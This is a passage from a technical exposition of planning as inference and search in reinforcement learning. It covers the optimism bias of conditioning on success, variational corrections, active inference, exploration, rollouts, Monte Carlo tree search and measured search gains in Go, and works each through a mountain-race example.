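On the ridge, the conditioned runner always takes the winning turn, because no winning run ended in the chasm. In the forest, the two turns stay equally likely. This runner wins with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3/4 = 85%, compared with 62.5% for the base policy and 100% for the best policy.

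Part of the shortfall comes from the incoherence that Karwowski and Douglas describe, and the rest comes from luck. The incoherence is that the 40% is calculated with a coin toss on the ridge, where the conditioned runner never errs.

### Conditioning on good luck

Every slow finish among the winning runs turned out well, so the posterior describes a runner who never loses. A real runner who copies its action probabilities still loses a quarter of the forest races, or 15% of all races. Assuming success raises the probability of both good actions and good luck, but the runner controls only the actions. The 60–40 split also appeared in the low-temperature limit of Todorov's model, where the controller could bias the luck but incurred a penalty for doing so.

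Conditioning on success can favour a gamble over a sure reward with the same expected value. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the base policy chooses each option half the time. Conditioning gives the sure option a weight of exp(0.5) = 1.649, but it gives the gamble the average of exp(1) and exp(0), which is 1.859. The agent therefore chooses the gamble with probability 1.859/3.508, or 53%. This happens because the exponential curves upwards, so a good outcome adds more to the average than an equally bad one takes away.

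The bias grows as the temperature falls. At β = 0.1 the agent chooses the gamble with probability 98.7%, and it would still do so with probability 58% if the sure reward were 0.9. Levine warns that an agent of this kind may take extreme risks as long as a very good outcome is possible. He traces the behaviour to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics of its world, at a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with that power would use it to remove the unlikely disasters from a risky action.

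### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction denies the agent this power. Instead of computing the exact posterior over trajectories, the planner looks for the closest distribution that a real agent could produce. This distribution q must keep the true transition rule and may change only the policy:

q(τ) = p(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Finding the best approximation within a restricted family is called variational inference. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality), so for any such q

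log p(success) = log E_q[ p(τ, success) / q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(τ, success) − log q(τ) ]

The transition probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel, which leaves

log p(success) ≥ E_q[ Σₜ R(sₜ,aₜ) − Σₜ log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π0(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

The right-hand side is the expected return minus the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the previous section's objective at β = 1. Maximising it replaces log Σ P exp(V) in the backward step with the ordinary average Σ P V, which returns the gamble to 50%.

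The corrected policy is no longer the true posterior. In the gamble, with rewards shifted so that the highest is zero, the probability of success is 0.645, while the best achievable bound corresponds to 0.607. The difference arises because the exact posterior makes lucky outcomes more likely than they really are. Levine admits that holding the dynamics fixed by hand is somewhat unsatisfying as probability theory, but shows that it is a standard kind of variational approximation.

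The correction can also fail when success is all or nothing. If a loss has weight 0, its reward is log 0, or minus infinity, so any risk of losing makes the expected reward minus infinity. The corrected runner would then avoid the forest and always win, which is the right result in this race. But if every route carried some risk of losing, the rule would score a 99% chance of winning the same as a 1% chance. Finite rewards avoid this problem, so the correction works better with graded rewards than with a strict condition of success.

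### Four kinds of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that researchers have used the name "planning as inference" for several different calculations on the same model. Marginal inference adds up the probability of every course of events. MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable one. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over chance outcomes. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues add a fourth type, planning inference, which finds the best policy, so later actions can depend on what has happened so far.

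A variant of the race distinguishes the four. Suppose the winning turn on the ridge is left on half of all days and right on the others, and a signpost there shows which. Suppose also that the forest has four equally likely kinds of weather, three of which allow a win.

| Type of inference | What the runner does | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | Ridge, then left whatever the signpost shows | 1/2 |
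| Marginal MAP | Forest, then either turn | 3/4 |
| Marginal, with a coin-toss prior | Forest 60%; ridge 40%, following the signpost | 85% |
| Planning | Ridge, following the signpost | 1 |

MAP compares single sequences of events, so it does not add up the three ways the forest can win. "Ridge, signpost left, turn left" has probability 1/2, as does the same sequence with right instead of left, while the forest in any one kind of weather has only 1/4. Marginal MAP adds up the three ways but has to fix the turn on the ridge before the runner sees the signpost. Only planning inference both averages over chance and allows the runner to react.

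All four types maximise an expression of the same form over distributions q of states and actions:

F(q) = (1/λ) { E_q[ log P + λR ] + H(q) }

Here log P stands for the log-probabilities of the starting state and the transitions, R is the total reward, and λ corresponds to 1/β. The types of inference differ only in the entropy term H. For marginal inference, it is the entropy of the starting state plus, at each step, H(s′,a|s), the joint uncertainty about the action and the next state. Planning inference replaces H(s′,a|s) with H(s′|s,a), which omits the uncertainty about the action. Marginal MAP subtracts the entropy of the whole action sequence from the marginal inference term, and MAP has no entropy term. Since H(s′,a|s) = H(a|s) + H(s′|s,a), planning inference is marginal inference without H(a|s), the bonus for a random policy.

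Planning inference is still optimistic at some values of λ. It maximises the average of exp(λR), so when λ = 1 it would still choose the gamble over the sure 0.5. This preference disappears as λ approaches zero, where the problem becomes a linear program that maximises the ordinary expected return. In the race, λ makes no difference because the only outcomes are winning and losing, so the policy with the highest average of exp(λR) is also the one that wins most often.

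If the dynamics are deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference have the same optimum, and marginal inference also leads to optimal choices if success is all or nothing. If the dynamics are random, marginal MAP is the closest of the established types to planning inference. But computing marginal MAP is NP-hard even for an ordinary MDP, whereas planning inference has an efficient exact solution.

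The exact solution becomes impractical when a state combines many variables, so the paper introduces an approximation called value belief propagation. It passes messages between small groups of variables, and in an ordinary MDP it reduces to the Bellman equation. It was tested on 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. When the dynamics were highly random, it beat even exact versions of the other types of inference. When they were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because approximation error then mattered more than the type of inference.

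In another test, the agent could make its task depend less on reacting to events, but doing so lowered the reward. Value belief propagation left the task unchanged and earned 1, while a marginal-MAP planner, which could not plan reactions, simplified the task and earned 0.33. On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, value belief propagation roughly matched the best method in the four that were nearly deterministic and clearly beat the marginal-MAP planner in the two that were more random. None of the six was as random as the synthetic problems where value belief propagation had its largest lead, so the competition results support the theory only for less random problems.

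### A posterior over whole policies

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids optimism by changing what the planner infers. He dispenses with optimality variables and puts the distribution on complete deterministic policies, each of which fixes one action for every state. With J(π) for the expected return of policy π, its weight is

p(π) ∝ exp(J(π))

The average over chance outcomes now comes before the exponential. The guaranteed 0.5 and the gamble both have J = 0.5, so each gets a probability of 50%. For a single decision, the result always matches the KL-regularised solution with a uniform base policy.

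The two can disagree when the agent may return to a state. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and either ends the episode or, with probability ρ, leads back to the same choice. A deterministic policy that waits will wait every time and earn 0, so the posterior puts e/(1 + e) = 73% on taking the reward, whatever ρ is. An agent that earns an entropy bonus makes a fresh random choice on each visit. Its soft value V satisfies

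exp(V) = exp(ρV) + e

At ρ = 1/2 this gives V = 1.60, so waiting is worth 0.80 against 1 for ending the episode, and the agent takes the reward only 55% of the time. Waiting is attractive partly because each return brings another entropy bonus. With a KL penalty relative to coin tosses, there is no such bonus, and the agent takes the reward 65% of the time. The remaining gap arises because the agent can choose differently on the next visit, while a sampled policy can't.

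In the original race, the win rate under Tolpin's method depends on how the agent uses the posterior. There are eight deterministic policies, since each must specify a turn even for the trail it doesn't take. Those that start on the ridge have 47% of the total weight, and 73% of that weight is on policies that take the winning turn. A runner who samples one policy and keeps to it wins 74% of the time, as in the KL-regularised solution at β = 1. But Tolpin defines the action probabilities at a state by averaging over all policies, including those that never reach it. The policies that go to the forest are split evenly by weight between the two ridge turns, so they pull the average for the winning turn down to 61%. A runner who used these averages at each fork would win only 68% of the time. Tolpin's algorithm samples an action only when a simulated run reaches the state, which may reduce this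 effect in practice.

Tolpin compared his method with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards entropy. In blackjack, where the best policy loses 0.06 per hand on average, his method lost 0.19 and soft actor-critic lost 0.32 at their default settings. With rewards a hundred times larger, his method lost 0.12, while soft actor-critic with an entropy weight of 0.01 lost 0.08. In a driving task with flat tyres, which method did better depended on the scale of the rewards. He does not claim that his method is better in general, because the two methods pursue different objectives. In his approach, the size of a reward expresses how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, so multiplying every reward by ten describes a different agent.

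### Active inference

The planners described so far have an accurate model of their environment. When a planner lacks one, an action can be useful for the information it provides. Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, includes the value of this information in the objective. It describes perception, learning and action as all minimising variational free energy, which measures how far the agent's beliefs q are from its model of the world. The model also includes a preference distribution p̂ over future states, which one can read as exp(reward) rescaled to sum to 1.

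For plans, the theory uses the expected free energy G. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, write it as

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence of the distribution over states the agent expects from the one it prefers. Ambiguity is the expected uncertainty of observations when the state and the world's parameters are known, so it is high where the senses are unreliable. Novelty is the information the agent expects to gain about unknown parameters, such as where a reward is hidden. A plan with low G therefore leads towards preferred states, through places where observations are clear, and lets the agent learn about unknown parameters.

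Minimising ordinary free energy doesn't produce G by itself. Nuijten and colleagues obtain it by adding three "epistemic priors" to the model, which favour plans and states according to the entropies and information gains they lead to. In their T-maze experiment, one of two arms holds a reward, and a cue in a third location reveals which. Over 200 episodes, the agent with the epistemic priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Agents without them never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time, whether or not they used the planning entropy term of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues.

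In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) argue that this is still not proper planning, because the objective performs marginal inference rather than a search for the best policy. They start from the free energy F, which the agent minimises, and add two corrections at each step:

F + Σₜ H(a|s) + Σₜ [ 2H(y|s,θ) − H(s′|s,a) − H(y|s) ]

Here y is an observation and θ the unknown parameters. The first sum is the planning correction, which removes the bonus for a random policy. The second sum supplies the expected free energy. One of its two H(y|s,θ) terms penalises ambiguity, and the other combines with −H(y|s) to reward novelty. The term −H(s′|s,a) supplies the remaining part of the risk.

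The later paper reports three grid-world tests with 1,000 episodes each. In RockSample, the agent can spend time on a noisy check of whether a rock is valuable. The full method collected 98.7% of the good rocks and averaged a reward of 4.01, while agents using the other methods went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, where the agent must locate hidden dangers, the full method succeeded in 40.7% of episodes and the next best in 24.0%. These results support the information terms. They provide little evidence about the planning correction, because no method in the comparison had the information terms without it. The earlier paper's objective lacked that correction and still succeeded in every episode of a maze with random transitions, so the case for adding it rests mainly on the derivation.

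#### Does information-seeking follow from the theory?

Supporters of active inference say curiosity follows from the same principle that governs perception. Others have questioned whether expected free energy is a variational quantity, and Nuijten and colleagues cite Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) on this question. The two derivations clarify the disagreement by proving that an agent minimising free energy will seek information if its model contains suitable priors, but not that it must have those priors. The T-maze agents without them showed no curiosity. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still computing, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand.

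A defender could reply that reward enters planning as inference in the same way, since Levine's exp(R) is also a modelling choice. This is fair, but it means that information-seeking is an assumption about what the agent values, and so is how much information counts relative to reward. The objective adds the two in the same units, so doubling all the rewards makes the agent less curious.

The T-maze doesn't require an agent to value information for its own sake either. Going straight to an arm succeeds half the time, while visiting the cue first always succeeds, so an agent that could plan "look at the cue, then go where it points" would visit the cue for the reward alone. The agents without epistemic priors couldn't represent that plan, because their planned actions didn't depend on what the cue would show. The experiment therefore shows that an information bonus can make up for this limitation,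 but not whether an agent without the limitation needs one.

### Exploring an unknown world

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that planning as inference ignores what the agent doesn't know. Its example has N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. The others give slightly less than 1. An agent that will act many times should try the second action once. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps taking that action. If it is −2, the agent switches to the first action, having received 3 less than if it had started there. The average loss over the two cases is 1.5.

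An agent that conditions on exponentiated expected reward assigns the second action an expected value of 0. With 100 actions, it tries that action with probability 0.4% at β = 1 and about one in two million at β = 0.1, even though the action has a 50% chance of being the best. The "posterior" over actions is therefore not the probability that an action is optimal given the evidence, despite what the term "optimality variable" suggests.

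Thompson sampling uses that probability directly. The agent samples one possible world from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. In this example, it tries the second action half the time until it learns that action's reward. If the reward is 2, the agent wastes one turn on average and loses 1. If the reward is −2, it loses 3, so the average loss is 2. For soft Q-learning, the version of planning as inference tested in the paper, the loss grows at least in proportion to N.

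The failure is worse when the agent must explore over several steps. In the DeepSea problem, the agent crosses an N × N grid and finds the reward only if it moves right at every step. An agent that moves at random succeeds once in 2ᴺ episodes, or about once in a million when N = 20. Soft Q-learning failed on large grids where Thompson sampling worked, both with exact tables and with neural networks.

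O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a fix called K-learning, which averages exp(Q/β) over the agent's beliefs about the true action values. In the example, the second action's weight becomes the average of exp(2/β) and exp(−2/β). At β = 0.1, its probability rises from one in two million to 99%. K-learning exponentiates before averaging, which is also what made conditioning overrate the gamble. This is a mistake when the uncertainty comes from luck, because the gamble is just as uncertain the next time, but it can be useful when the agent doesn't know an action's true value, because a single trial reveals that value and the agent can use it from then on.

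The objection has limits. Those who raise it accept that algorithms based on planning as inference perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, and that the framework helps to explain how those algorithms work. A planner that receives a correct world model M has nothing to explore, so the objection doesn't affect the race or the other examples with known odds. It does apply to Levine's claim that a natural exploration strategy is one of the framework's benefits, because entropy makes an agent vary its actions without directing it to those it knows least about. Novelty in active inference does direct exploration, by adding a value for information. An agent that plans over its own future beliefs doesn't need this addition, but O'Donoghue and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in all but the simplest problems, because the number of possible histories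 grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

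## Searching ahead from the base policy

Reweighting and conditioning both require a measure of how good each action is. We could calculate this by hand for the race, but chess and Go have far too many positions. A planner with a world model can instead simulate what follows each action from the agent's current state. The base policy supplies the later moves in these simulations, and in more elaborate methods it also influences which moves the planner simulates most often.

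### Rollouts

In the simplest method, the planner simulates each available action, lets the base policy choose every later action, and records the return. Each of these simulations is called a rollout. The planner averages the returns from many rollouts for each action and picks the action with the highest average. The agent takes that action, and the planner repeats the process from the next state.

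*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) calls the result the rollout policy. The averages estimate the base policy's action values, so the method amounts to one round of policy iteration, except that the planner evaluates and improves the base policy only in states the agent reaches.

In the mountain race, coin-toss rollouts therefore favour the forest, which wins 75% of races, as in the first round of policy iteration. The planner needs enough rollouts to rank the trails correctly. With ten per trail, it ranks them the wrong way round about 12% of the time, and with a hundred, about once in ten thousand. (In this race the error would actually help, because a runner who reached the ridge would plan again there and find the winning turn.)

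### The policy improvement theorem

With exact averages, the rollout policy is never worse than its base policy. This follows from a more general result, the policy improvement theorem. Write V0 and Q0 for the value and action value under the base policy π0, and V1 for the value under a revised policy π1. Let g(s) be the gain from letting π1 choose one action in state s and then returning to π0:

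g(s) = Σₐ π1(a|s) Q0(s,a) − V0(s)

The theorem says that if g(s) ≥ 0 in every state, then V1(s) ≥ V0(s) in every state.

To prove it, write out the Bellman equation for π1 and the definition of g:

V1(s) = Σₐ π1(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V1(s′) ]

V0(s) + g(s) = Σₐ π1(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V0(s′) ]

Subtracting the second from the first removes the rewards. With D for the difference V1 − V0, this leaves

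D(s) = g(s) + γ Σₐ π1(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) D(s′)

The same equation holds for D(s′), so we can substitute it repeatedly. If episodes end or γ is below 1, the remainder vanishes and

D(s) = E[ g(s₀) + γ g(s₁) + γ² g(s₂) + … ]

where the states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on are those the agent visits under π1. If no gain is negative, the sum can't be negative either, which proves the theorem.

The rollout policy meets the condition because the largest action value in a state is at least as high as the average. A planner that revises only some states also meets it, because g is zero wherever the policy stays the same. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, 2021) relies on this fact to improve a policy one state at a time while the agent is acting.

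The formula also shows why rollouts miss the best route. Choosing the forest gains 3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8 at the start and nothing afterwards, which gives the 75%. Choosing the ridge and then the winning turn loses 1/8 at the start and gains 1/2 on the ridge, for a total gain of 3/8, but coin-toss rollouts from the start show only the loss.

### Looking further ahead

In the race, policy iteration needed a second round to find the ridge route. *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that N rounds solve any problem with N decisions. The first round gets the last decision right, since no later choice can affect it. The second round gets the last two right, and so on. The proof covers problems without chance events, but the same backward argument applies to the race.

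Repeating rounds in simulation takes a lot of computation, because every choice within a second-round rollout needs rollouts of its own. The planner could instead try every combination of choices. In the race, a full two-step search finds the best route by comparing only four. But ten decisions with 30 options each give about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences, so planners usually search a few steps ahead and estimate the value of the states where they stop.

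Bertsekas notes that control engineers have long used this method, which they call model predictive control. The controller optimises its next few actions, takes only the first, and plans again from the state it reaches.

Oren and colleagues prove a theorem about searches that stop at a boundary. Their earlier result concerned a planner that can revise actions in only some states and has information about what happens outside them. A planner with a partial model or limited stored experience lacks that information, so it ends the simulation when it leaves the set and adds the base policy's value for the state it reaches. Solving this cut-off problem gives a value at least as high as one step of lookahead followed by the base policy, and no higher than the best value achievable by revising actions in those states. The cut-off doesn't lower the value if the agent can't return after leaving the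 set. If it can return, the estimate leaves out the benefit of acting better on the next visit.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

Even a short search can greatly improve a policy. Bertsekas explains this by comparing lookahead with Newton's method, which solves a nonlinear equation by repeated approximation. Each step replaces the curve with its tangent at the current guess, then solves the resulting linear equation to get the next guess.

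The Bellman equation for the best policy is nonlinear because it contains a maximum. Suppose a planner guesses the value of every state and uses those guesses to find the action that attains the maximum in each state. Fixing those actions removes the maximum and makes the equation linear. The solution to the linear equation is the true value of the one-step lookahead policy, which always takes those actions. This value is also the next estimate that Newton's method produces from the planner's guess.

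Bertsekas demonstrates this with a controller designed to bring a number x to zero. With all his coefficients set to 1, a push u moves x to x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost is 1.618x². Suppose the controller uses x² as its estimate of the future cost from any position x, which is 38% too low. It then minimises x² + u² + (x + u)², so it always pushes halfway to zero. The first step costs 1.25x² and each later step costs a quarter as much as the one before, for a total of 1.25x²/(1 − 0.25) = 1.667x², only 3% more than the minimum. Using 1.667x² as the next estimate gives a policy whose total cost is within 0.01% of the minimum.

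A bad guess can still make the total cost infinite. This happens if the controller assumes zero future cost, because it then never pushes. Looking one step further ahead fixes this, because the minimum one-step cost from x, with zero cost afterwards, is x², the guess that worked before. Bertsekas makes the general point that longer lookahead widens the range of guesses from which the method succeeds. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy whatever the guess.

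Bertsekas's historical example is TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the 1990s. A neural network trained in advance estimated how good each position was. During play, the program searched only one or two moves ahead, because the dice make the number of continuations grow very quickly. The 1996 version added simulated continuations of the game, which Tesauro named rollouts. It stopped each one after several moves and used the network to estimate the position reached. According to Bertsekas, the program played much better with rollouts than without them. He concludes that the calculation during play matters more than the training beforehand.

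Chang objects that Newton's method is fast only from a good starting point, and that there is no general rule for finding base policies that provide one. He also points out that no known result guarantees that a better base policy produces a better rollout policy. A variant of the race shows that such a guarantee would be false. Suppose one forest turn wins 3/4 of the time and the other 1/4, and the base policy takes the winning turn on the ridge 60% of the time. If it picks either forest turn with equal probability, the rollout value is 1/2 for the forest and 0.6 for the ridge, so the runner takes the ridge, plans again there and always wins. If the base policy instead always takes the better forest turn, it is at least as good in every state. But the forest's rollout value is now 3/4, so the runner goes there and wins only 3/4 of the time.

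### Monte Carlo tree search

Searching every option to the same depth wastes most of the computation on bad moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible futures and runs more simulations on the promising parts. It became famous through AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the version in AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which runs 1,600 simulations per move. A neural network supplies a base policy π0 and estimates the value of each position.

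Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c π0(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a in state s, n(s,a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the sum of n(s,a) over all actions in that state. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions to which the base policy gives high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of this term.

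When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the planner adds it to the tree and stores the network's probabilities for its moves. The planner also assigns the position a value. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that AlphaGo took half of this value from a fast rollout and half from a network. AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's estimate. If the game has ended, the planner uses the actual result instead. It then goes back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

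After the last simulation, the improved policy assigns each action a probability equal to its share of the visits, n(s,a)/N(s). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the same selection rule in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which stops searching early once no other move can overtake the most visited one.

To apply the method to the race, we set c = 1, use coin tosses as the base policy, and start from the coin-toss values of 1/2 for the ridge and 3/4 for the forest. We always count a forest finish as 0.75 to keep luck out of the example. Suppose the search visits the ridge first and, on its second visit, happens to try the turn that leads to the chasm.

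| Simulations | Visits to ridge | Visits to forest | Average for ridge | Average for forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | none yet |
| 15 | 2 | 13 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 3 | 13 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 81 | 19 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

After the chasm, the search goes to the forest 13 times in a row. These visits raise the second term of the ridge's score until the sixteenth simulation returns to the ridge and tries the other turn. From then on, simulations that reach the ridge usually take the winning turn, so the ridge's average rises towards 1. With plain rollouts, the ridge's average would have stayed at 1/2 however many the planner ran. Tree search avoids that incoherence by updating its later choices along with the first one.

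### What the visit counts approximate

The selection rule began as a heuristic. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that AlphaGo's designers related it to an earlier rule with a theoretical basis, but that nobody published a complete proof. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later showed that the visit shares approximate the policy that maximises

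Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − λ KL(π0‖π)

where λ is roughly c/√N. This resembles the KL-penalised objective from earlier, except that the penalty shrinks as the number of simulations grows and the two policies inside the divergence have changed places.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. Differentiating the objective with respect to π(a|s) gives

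Q(s,a) + λ π0(a|s) / π(a|s)

Substituting n(s,a)/N for π(a|s) and c/√N for λ turns the second term into c π0(a|s) √N / n(s,a). This is the selection score, apart from the 1 added to the denominator. Each simulation therefore goes to the action where a little more probability would raise the objective most. At the optimum no action has an advantage, so all the scores equal some common number u, and

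π(a|s) = λ π0(a|s) / (u − Q(s,a))

where u makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the race after 100 simulations, λ is 0.1 and the averages are 0.944 and 0.75. The formula gives 80.5% for the ridge and 19.5% for the forest, while the search made 81 visits to one and 19 to the other. Grill and colleagues prove that if the optimum stays fixed while the search runs, the gap for any action is at most (k − 1)/(k + N), where k is the number of actions. During a real search the averages change, so the visits follow a moving target.

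With the reversed divergence, the planner never entirely rules out an action that the base policy takes, because KL(π0‖π) becomes infinite if the revised policy gives that action zero probability. With values of 1 for the ridge and 0.75 for the forest, λ = 0.01 leaves the forest with 2% of the probability. The exponential formula for the usual KL penalty would leave it with about one part in 70 billion with the same λ. A search needs to keep trying actions that look bad to some extent, because its average for a rarely tried action may be wrong.

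The shrinking penalty for divergence also depends on thinking time, unlike a fixed penalty. An agent that runs more simulations departs further from its base policy when the evidence supports it.

With few simulations, the visit shares can approximate the optimum poorly. Ten simulations can produce probabilities only in steps of a tenth, and a good move that the search discovers late gets too few visits. Grill and colleagues therefore compute the optimum directly from the averages. Their version reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations.

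Frankston and Howard apply the formula at every position in the tree, working back from the end. In their toy game, going left earns 1 and going right leads to a choice between −3 and 2. If rollouts make that choice by coin toss, going right is valued at −0.5, so the planner goes left. Their method assumes an improved choice at the second step, and with 1,003 simulations it goes right 98.4% of the time. It has the disadvantage of distributing simulations according to the base policy instead of adapting as it learns, but this lets a graphics processor evaluate many positions together. The method was often more than 40 times faster than standard tree search when searching from a single position, and about three times faster on large batches.

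Weichart improves the selection rule by making it explore actions more when their results vary widely. His rules matched or outperformed the corresponding standard rules on a range of benchmarks without extra computation.

### How much search adds

Go programs give the clearest measurements of what search adds, because researchers can turn the search off and let the network choose moves alone. Researchers measure strength on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) cites ratings of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network alone and 5,185 with tree search, a gain of 2,130 points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives ratings at different search budgets for KataGo, whose network alone plays like a weak professional, at about 2,738. Eight simulations per move add about 325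 points and 512 add about 1,762, or roughly 240 points per doubling between those budgets.

The KataGo figures for search come from games between versions of the same program, and they depend on the assumption that ratings add up across opponents. In the paper, specially trained opponents beat programs with superhuman ratings, so a high rating doesn't guarantee good moves in every position.

The tree accounts for only part of the gain from search. In *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), every search method clearly beat the network alone at 800 simulations per move, including a flat search that does not adapt within its simulations. Tree search was only about 85 Elo points stronger than flat search on average, but its advantage grew with more simulations.

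The quality of the base policy inside the search matters too. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) examined how often Gomoku and Go agents answer a threat that forces a defence. The researchers trained agents with a preference for such answers added at the root of the search. These agents answered almost every time when the preference was on during play, but the rates fell to 26.3% in Gomoku and 33.8% in Go when it was off.

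Search during play often adds much less outside board games. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own world model, on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. On a scale where random play scores 0 and full MuZero 100, agents that searched only during training had a median score of 90.3. An agent that looked only one step ahead during training and never searched during play scored 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came through training. In a separate comparison, search during play added 7.4 points, and only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly.

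This conflicts with Bertsekas's view that search during play matters more than training. His main examples are games with exactly known rules, where small differences between moves can decide the result and the program can search far ahead. Hamrick and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks with a learned model, and their networks may already have learned most of what search could find. The evidence supports Bertsekas's view for Go, but not as a general claim.

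### Wrong models and wrong values

The policy improvement theorem assumes correct action values, so a search with a wrong model can make the agent much worse. Suppose the runner's map swaps the two turns on the ridge. A full search then takes the ridge and the turn into the chasm, losing every race, whereas coin tosses would win 5/8 of them. One round of rollouts still chooses the forest and wins 3/4 of the time, because swapping the turns doesn't change the average result of a coin toss on the ridge. A deeper search makes better use of a correct model but depends more on the model's details.

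Hamrick and colleagues found signs that running far more simulations than usual can make trained MuZero agents perform worse. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because small errors in the learned model accumulated over long simulations. In unfamiliar mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game, performance rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply.

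Even when the real simulator replaced the learned model, the median gain over the baseline was only about 2 points. Performance in the new mazes still fell when the search reached 3,125 simulations, which suggests that the value estimates also contained errors.

They exposed these errors by replacing tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action regardless of the base policy. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try all five actions once and pick the one with the highest estimated value, yet this did substantially worse than following the base policy without search. This is probably because the network trains mostly on situations its own policy leads to, so its estimates are least reliable after actions it seldom takes. A planner that picks the highest estimate therefore tends to pick an overestimate. Tree search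 avoids much of this problem because the base policy directs most simulations towards familiar actions.

### Letting the update depend on the error

Oren and colleagues build this protection into the update itself. They assume that each estimate equals the true action value plus a random error with variance σ², and they work with advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the base policy's average. Before seeing the estimate Â(s,a), the planner expects the true advantage to be around zero, with variance τ². For normally distributed errors, Bayes' rule then gives a best guess of

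τ² / (τ² + σ²(s,a)) × Â(s,a)

where σ²(s,a) is now the error variance of the advantage estimate. An exact estimate keeps its full size, and a very noisy one shrinks almost to zero. Putting these best guesses into the ordinary KL-penalised objective gives

π1(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) exp[ τ² Â(s,a) / ( β (τ² + σ²(s,a)) ) ]

This is the reweighting formula with a separate temperature for each action, higher where the estimate is less certain.

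Suppose two actions have equal base probabilities and estimated advantages of 0.20 and 0.15. At β = 0.1, ordinary reweighting makes the first action 1.65 times as likely as the second, since exp(0.05/0.1) = 1.65. If the second estimate is exact but the first has an error variance equal to τ², the first estimate shrinks to 0.10 and the second action becomes 1.65 times as likely as the first. The rule also shrinks negative estimates towards zero, so it is not simply pessimistic. An action that looks bad on weak evidence keeps more of its base probability than under ordinary reweighting.

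In tree search, visit counts provide a measure of uncertainty, because the error in an average falls as the number of visits grows. Gumbel AlphaZero, a modern relative of AlphaGo Zero, sets one temperature for all the actions in a position, based on the most visited one. Oren and colleagues gave each action its own temperature. On a 9×9 Go board, after equal training, their version was 107.8 Elo points stronger on average over five training runs. When they added a network output that predicts the value of each action separately, the lead grew to 277 points. The same addition made the original method worse, as one would expect if it gave unreliable predictions too much weight.

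They also tested policy iteration in 20 grid worlds, with artificial noise that matched their assumptions about errors. Their rule beat every alternative, and rules that subtracted a penalty for uncertainty did not help. Approximate versions of their rule improved the average results of two methods that don't use tree search, one on ten simulated control tasks and the other on four tasks where the agent learns only from recorded data. The researchers tuned their settings for each method, as they did for the baselines, so the gains may depend partly on tuning.

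Their convergence theorem guarantees that repeated updates reach the best values if the base policy gives every action some probability and the errors are independent, average zero, and have known variances that shrink to zero. Value networks may not meet these conditions. If a network consistently overestimates an unfamiliar action and the planner assigns the estimate a low variance, the formula will still shift probability towards that action.

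## Training the base policy on the planner's choices

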